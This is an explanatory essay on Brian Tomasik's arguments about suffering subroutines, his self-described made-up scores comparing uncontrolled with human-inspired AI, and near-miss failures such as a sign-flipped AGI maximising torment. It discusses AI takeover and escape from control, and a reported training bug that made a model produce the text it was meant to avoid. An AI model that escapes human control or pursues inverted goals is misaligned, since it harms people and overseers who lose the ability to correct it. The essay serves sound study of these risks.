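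Stafforini's objection combines a claim about what consciousness is with a prediction about what an uncontrolled AI would build. He could be right that suffering is an objective fact but wrong in his prediction, because an AI might build conscious workers. Tomasik's position has a different weakness, which is that if concern is partly a choice, someone who ignores simple programs hasn't made a factual mistake. Tomasik accepts this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), where he says that people might choose to ignore such programs even after careful reflection. He replies that anyone who cares about a process in an animal needs some reason not to care about a similar process elsewhere.

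### Suffering subroutines and robot workers

A subroutine is a part of a program that does a particular job. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011 for processes inside a larger system that might suffer although nobody built them to have experiences. He had learned of the idea two years earlier from the researcher Carl Shulman.

In the dialogue, Tomasik imagines an AI that wants to study string theory. It might set up many research teams that compete for computing power and get a reward for each discovery. The designer could make discoveries pleasant or make them a brief relief from constant discomfort. The AI would also need robots to build its projects in space and supervisors to coordinate them. He expects the robots to enjoy their work, because their makers would design them to want to do it, though they might find wasted effort mildly unpleasant.

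One objection is that a single AI with a single goal wouldn't need competing workers, and could perhaps replace trial and error with exact mathematics. Tomasik replies that competition helps solve many problems, and that physical construction would need workers even if pure research didn't. Shulman objects that subroutines could also be happy, so he prefers the term "sentient subroutines". Given Tomasik's values, though, happy subroutines would do little to make up for suffering ones.

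Tomasik is unsure how far to take the idea. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, he writes that present-day software barely moves him emotionally. He also notes that a very broad test for preferences would cover electrons, which "prefer" to be further apart. If electrons counted, fundamental physics would probably matter astronomically more than any software.

If subroutines do count, a future that is good for people could still contain a lot of suffering. Tomasik imagines a paradise of simulated humans who never consciously suffer. Simpler processes within their simulated brains might suffer, such as signals for an action that are overridden by stronger signals, and so might processes in the computers that run the simulation. He thinks such a world might have more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human brains are more complex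 than the robots needed to make paperclips. But an AI that cared only about paperclips might also run huge numbers of simulations of evolution to learn about alien life, and the simulated animals could suffer too.

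## Whether alignment work lowers or raises expected suffering

If software can suffer, an AI that killed every animal on Earth might still fill space with new suffering. Alignment work (research to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) therefore reduces suffering only if the futures it makes more likely contain less suffering than the ones it makes less likely. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik tried to compare these futures by giving each source of suffering a score, though he calls the scores made up. Negative scores represent suffering caused and positive scores represent suffering prevented, in arbitrary units.

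### Tomasik's made-up scores

Tomasik compares a typical uncontrolled AI with a "human-inspired" one. His toy example of the first is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks this example is almost certainly too simple, but useful until people develop more realistic scenarios. He doesn't total his scores, but they are easy to add up.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
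|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme behaviour | −10 | no score |
| Enlarging the universe | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | no score | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | no score | −15 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | no score | −3 |
| Preserving wild animals on Earth and elsewhere | no score | −0.2 |
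| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no score | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The first row covers robot workers, virtual scientists and processes inside the AI itself. Human empathy might lead to gentler designs, but human values are complicated, and fulfilling them often takes constant computing, for example to keep pleasant simulated lives running, while a paperclip takes no more computing once it is made. Tomasik also suspects that paperclip factories would be monotonous, with few accidents and no hunger or predators, so they might need few conscious minds once they were running.

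Tomasik scores experiments much worse because an AI would want to understand brains, ecosystems and perhaps alien life. He cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. An AI might therefore run huge numbers of detailed simulations without giving the creatures in them anything like an anaesthetic. Tomasik expects humans to be somewhat kinder, just as they already try to reduce pain in animal experiments.

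Later in the essay he gives a reason to doubt that these simulations would be so detailed. Simulating a planet's exact physics would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would have to simplify. But it could still simulate in detail whatever interested it most, which might well be the living things.

His −10 for strange behaviour, which he follows with a question mark, covers possibilities such as spending every resource on checking whether physics allows some button worth astronomically more than anything else. The −100 for enlarging the universe covers the chance that an AI could change physics to make the universe bigger, longer-lasting or able to hold far more computation. That figure is a small probability multiplied by an enormous amount of suffering. He gives humans −70 instead because some of them might object to, say, re-creating the Holocaust in new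 parts of the cosmos.

The −100 for simulations that people value covers cases such as violent video games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders eat insects on the ceiling. Tomasik doesn't expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering, but there could be very many of them. The +50 is for ways of reducing suffering that nobody can imagine yet, which humans are more likely to look for.

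### How easily the ranking changes

By these scores, human-inspired AI is worse, but only by 18.2 units, or about 9% of the uncontrolled total. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", and modest changes to the scores can reverse the order. If the simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired total would be −208.2, slightly better than the uncontrolled total. Scoring strange behaviour at −30 would also make human-inspired AI the better outcome.

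A different kind of goal would change the totals much more. An AI whose goal was to eliminate cancer, which Tomasik calls a minimiser, would aim for a smaller universe because there would be fewer places for cancer to occur. He changes its score for altering the universe from −100 to +50, because he guesses that expanding the universe is twice as easy as shrinking it. This raises the total for uncontrolled AI from −210 to −60. He thinks minimisers are less common than maximisers but doesn't know by how much. If one uncontrolled AI in four were a minimiser, the average would be −172.5. He adds that a sophisticated AI would plausibly have both kinds of goal, since animals do well with a combination of pleasure and pain.

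In the same essay, Tomasik writes that controlled AI seems "more likely good than bad". This is compatible with his total scores, because controlled AI could be better in most futures and still worse on average. His remark that a "first-guess calculation" may favour human-inspired AI is harder to reconcile with them. He may have changed some scores after writing it, perhaps as his confidence in human control fell from 65% to 52%, but nothing in the essay confirms this.

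The scores aren't enough to determine whether alignment work is good, because they compare only two kinds of AI. Alignment work also affects what an AI is like when humans lose control of it. An AI that escapes control after years of training in human values may be very different from a paperclip maximiser.

### Near misses

Tomasik develops this point in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that he wrote no earlier than 2018. He uses "near miss" to mean an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces great suffering. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, whose goal does not specifically involve minds, such an AI might create a great many creatures of the kinds that people sympathise with and get something important about them wrong.

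In SignFlip, his most extreme example, humans give an AGI a perfect formula, V, for everything they value and tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips a sign in the machine's memory, so the AGI minimises V instead. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, and the result is worse the more accurately the formula captures what humans value.

Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would correct errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check one another's formulas for human mistakes. But he points out that people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. The aide replied that it was "legitimate", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a gibberish reply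 would have done no harm.

A similar error has already occurred in AI training. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), describes a language model that OpenAI meant to train to avoid text that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model instead learned to produce as much of that text as possible. This is good evidence that sign errors can get past competent engineers, but much weaker evidence that one could survive testing in a system powerful enough to colonise space.

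MisconfiguredMinds is Tomasik's slightly more realistic example. Humans ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the earlier essay, he suggested that an AI might cause this by leaving out detail to save computing power. The suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AGI would not be trying to cause it, but it could still cover a large part of the universe.

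The safest moral view to give an AGI differs between the two examples. In SignFlip, negative utilitarianism is no safer than classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, because both have the same worst outcome. The safest view would be one that valued happiness and ignored suffering, because reversing it would lead only to a universe without happiness. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism is the safest because an AGI that held it would not try to fill the universe with minds.

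Concern for animals could also increase suffering. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik estimates that an AGI could simulate about 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one human. He weights suffering by neuron count raised to the power of 2/5, which makes a cow's suffering matter about a quarter as much as a human's, and the suffering of 28 cows about as much as that of seven humans. If the AGI was going to build its minds badly, persuading it to include cows would make the outcome worse.

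### One chance in a million

Tomasik uses a calculation to show why a tiny risk of SignFlip might matter. He supposes that the worst possible future contains 1,000,000 units of suffering and the default future contains 1. An AGI that cares about suffering could then prevent at most 1 unit, but if a sign error made it maximise suffering instead, it would create 1,000,000.

Let p be the chance of a sign error, and assume that the AGI otherwise prevents all suffering. Expected suffering is then:

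p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0

This is more than the default of 1 unit whenever p is greater than one in a million. If p is one in 100,000, giving the AGI a concern for suffering would prevent at most 1 unit of suffering but lead to an expected 10 units.

The argument works because suffering is rare compared with how much there could be. Happiness is also rare in this sense, so an AGI that tried to maximise happiness but minimised it by mistake would destroy only the small amount that would otherwise have existed. Someone who mainly wants more happiness therefore has less to fear from a sign error than someone who mainly wants less suffering.

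One millionth is only an illustration, and the threshold for p depends on it. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, p would have to be above one in a thousand. Nobody knows p or how much of the possible suffering the default future would hold. The calculation also covers only one part of alignment work, giving an AGI a concern for suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no overall opinion on whether concern for suffering does harm on balance. He suspects such concern is quite positive among people who can research these problems, but is less sure about writing it into an AGI.

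### The curve

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. With no alignment research, AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, and the risk of a near miss is close to zero. With perfect research, the AI shares human values exactly and the risk is zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises it before the peak and lowers it after. Tomasik doesn't say which side of the peak we are on.

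Tomasik warns that the curve shows only near-miss risk, and that near misses may not be worse overall. The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid them in its simulations. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and create much less of it. But failures close to SignFlip could be terrible enough to outweigh everything else even if they are very unlikely. He says he doesn't know enough to have firm opinions.

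With rough numbers, a near miss only about twice as bad as a typical uncontrolled AI could cancel the expected benefit of alignment research. Suppose a controlled future contains 20 fewer units of suffering than one with a typical uncontrolled AI, and research makes a controlled future 10 percentage points more likely. The research then prevents 2 units of suffering in expectation. If it also makes a near miss 1 percentage point more likely, that gain disappears once a near miss is 200 units worse than a typical uncontrolled AI. Tomasik scores a typical uncontrolled AI at −210, so such a near miss would score −410.

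A defender of alignment work could answer that the safe left-hand end of the curve, where an AI's goals are far from human ones, was never available. Everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they ask, so ordinary commercial work would bring its goals somewhere near human ones even without altruists' help. The realistic choice would then be between a near miss and success, and more research would help. Today's language models fit this answer better than a paperclip maximiser does, because developers train them on human writing, which is full of ideas about suffering.

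The answer is persuasive about the far left of the curve but not conclusive about the rest. Training might still leave an AI with unintended goals that have little to do with people. An AI closer to human values might be more likely to fill space with sentient beings, some of whom would suffer. Whether successful alignment is better than a near miss depends partly on what humans would do with an AI they controlled.

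Alignment work also includes very different projects. An AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction doesn't need a complete formula for human values, so a sign error would have less to reverse. Research on how sign errors happen probably lowers near-miss risk wherever we are on the curve. These differences are a reason to judge projects separately and to fund a portfolio in which work on the worst failures offsets the risks other projects create. This approach is more useful than a single verdict on alignment, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty, because people can offset a risk only if they have some idea of how large it is.

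Tomasik similarly thinks that people who worry about near misses can do more good by researching how to avoid them than by increasing or reducing alignment research in general. He mentions the principle of "separation from hyperexistential risk", under which engineers keep an AI's design far from any that could produce outcomes worse than extinction.

### What Tomasik recommends

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik scores possible projects out of 10 by their value to people who want to reduce suffering. He gives 10 to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, for which he lists no drawbacks, and to AI safety work that aims mainly to prevent suffering. He gives 4 to ordinary work on controlling AI and giving it the right values. He supports this work because controlled AI seemed more likely to be good and few people were working on the problem,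 but he notes that control might increase suffering and that the field might grow so large that extra help would matter less.

Tomasik gives a score of 3 to research on the economics and politics of an AI takeoff. He gives 2 to promoting cooperation on AI values, influencing the morals of those likely to control AI, and making brain emulation safer. He is more confident that safer emulation would reduce suffering, because emulated humans would rarely be pure minimisers and would usually want to colonise space anyway. He still scores it low, partly because he thinks AGI designed from scratch is slightly more likely to come first.

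Suffering-focused safety work would try to make AI fail in less harmful ways. Engineers might prefer minimisers to maximisers, or simple goals that need fewer suffering subroutines. An AI told to make at least one paperclip on every planet could do so with few resources and use the rest to run simulations to check its work. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would have fewer resources left for simulations. But the first AI might seek fewer planets and would be easier to bargain with, so it is unclear which would cause less suffering.

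Tomasik sees problems with his most obvious suggestion, stopping AI from colonising space. Anyone who could stop it could probably control the AI completely. Many AI scientists might also want AI to colonise space, in the hope that even if it killed humanity, it would at least spread life through the galaxy.

Tomasik chooses to work mainly on questions specific to suffering and to give money to AGI safety when good opportunities arise. He estimated that several times as many brilliant altruists were working on AGI safety as on suffering in the far future. One advantage of AGI safety is that people with many different values can support it. His mixed strategy fits the weak support he gives MIRI in his table.

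Tomasik wanted people to decide whether human control was desirable before they pushed hard for it, and he allowed 5 to 10 years to do so. Counting from 2014, that period would have ended by 2024 at the latest. Over that period, his own answer moved closer to even odds, while other people went ahead with alignment work.

### Other views of alignment work

DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks, meaning good under a wide range of assumptions. It would reduce the chance that an uncontrolled AI runs vast numbers of suffering computations or starts destructive conflicts, and it would give people more time to think before they settle space. But it could also help cruel people control a powerful technology, produce near misses in which an AI is almost aligned, or lead to an AI that spreads sentient life without preventing its suffering. Human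 values have allowed slavery and factory farming, so an AI that follows them may not treat digital minds well.

DiGiovanni prefers research on preventing conflict between AIs, which might threaten or cause suffering to gain an advantage even if none of them wanted suffering. One proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", an extra preference about something harmless, so that anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would target that preference instead of its other goals. Tomasik's scores don't include such conflicts. If they caused a large part of future suffering, we could learn very little from the difference of 18.2 units between his totals. Sotala and Gloor are more positive about ordinary safety work, arguing that some of it will also help to prevent s-risks. They add that there may be further safeguards specifically against these risks.

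The same doubts apply to proposals to pause AI development so that safety work can catch up. Vinding thinks it is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be good overall, and he expects other ways of reducing s-risks to do more. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he thinks it is roughly as urgent to prevent horrific futures under human control as under AI control. Tomasik's 52% estimate supports Vinding's doubt about which kind of future is better, but not his claim of equal urgency. Tomasik thought slower progress towards AGI was probably good, but he advised against lobbying for restrictions in the short term because it would turn AI developers into opponents.

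*The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes judging policies by their effect on suffering. It calls for research on whether existing proposals meet that standard and how governments might change them, with particular attention to animals, the long-term future and artificial suffering. Such research could appeal to people who don't put suffering first, since almost every plausible moral theory treats suffering as very important. Some policies, such as limits on painful experiments with digital minds, might reduce suffering whoever ends up in control. The value of a policy that mainly keeps humans in control would still depend on whether human control lowers or raises suffering, a question to which Tomasik gives nearly even odds.
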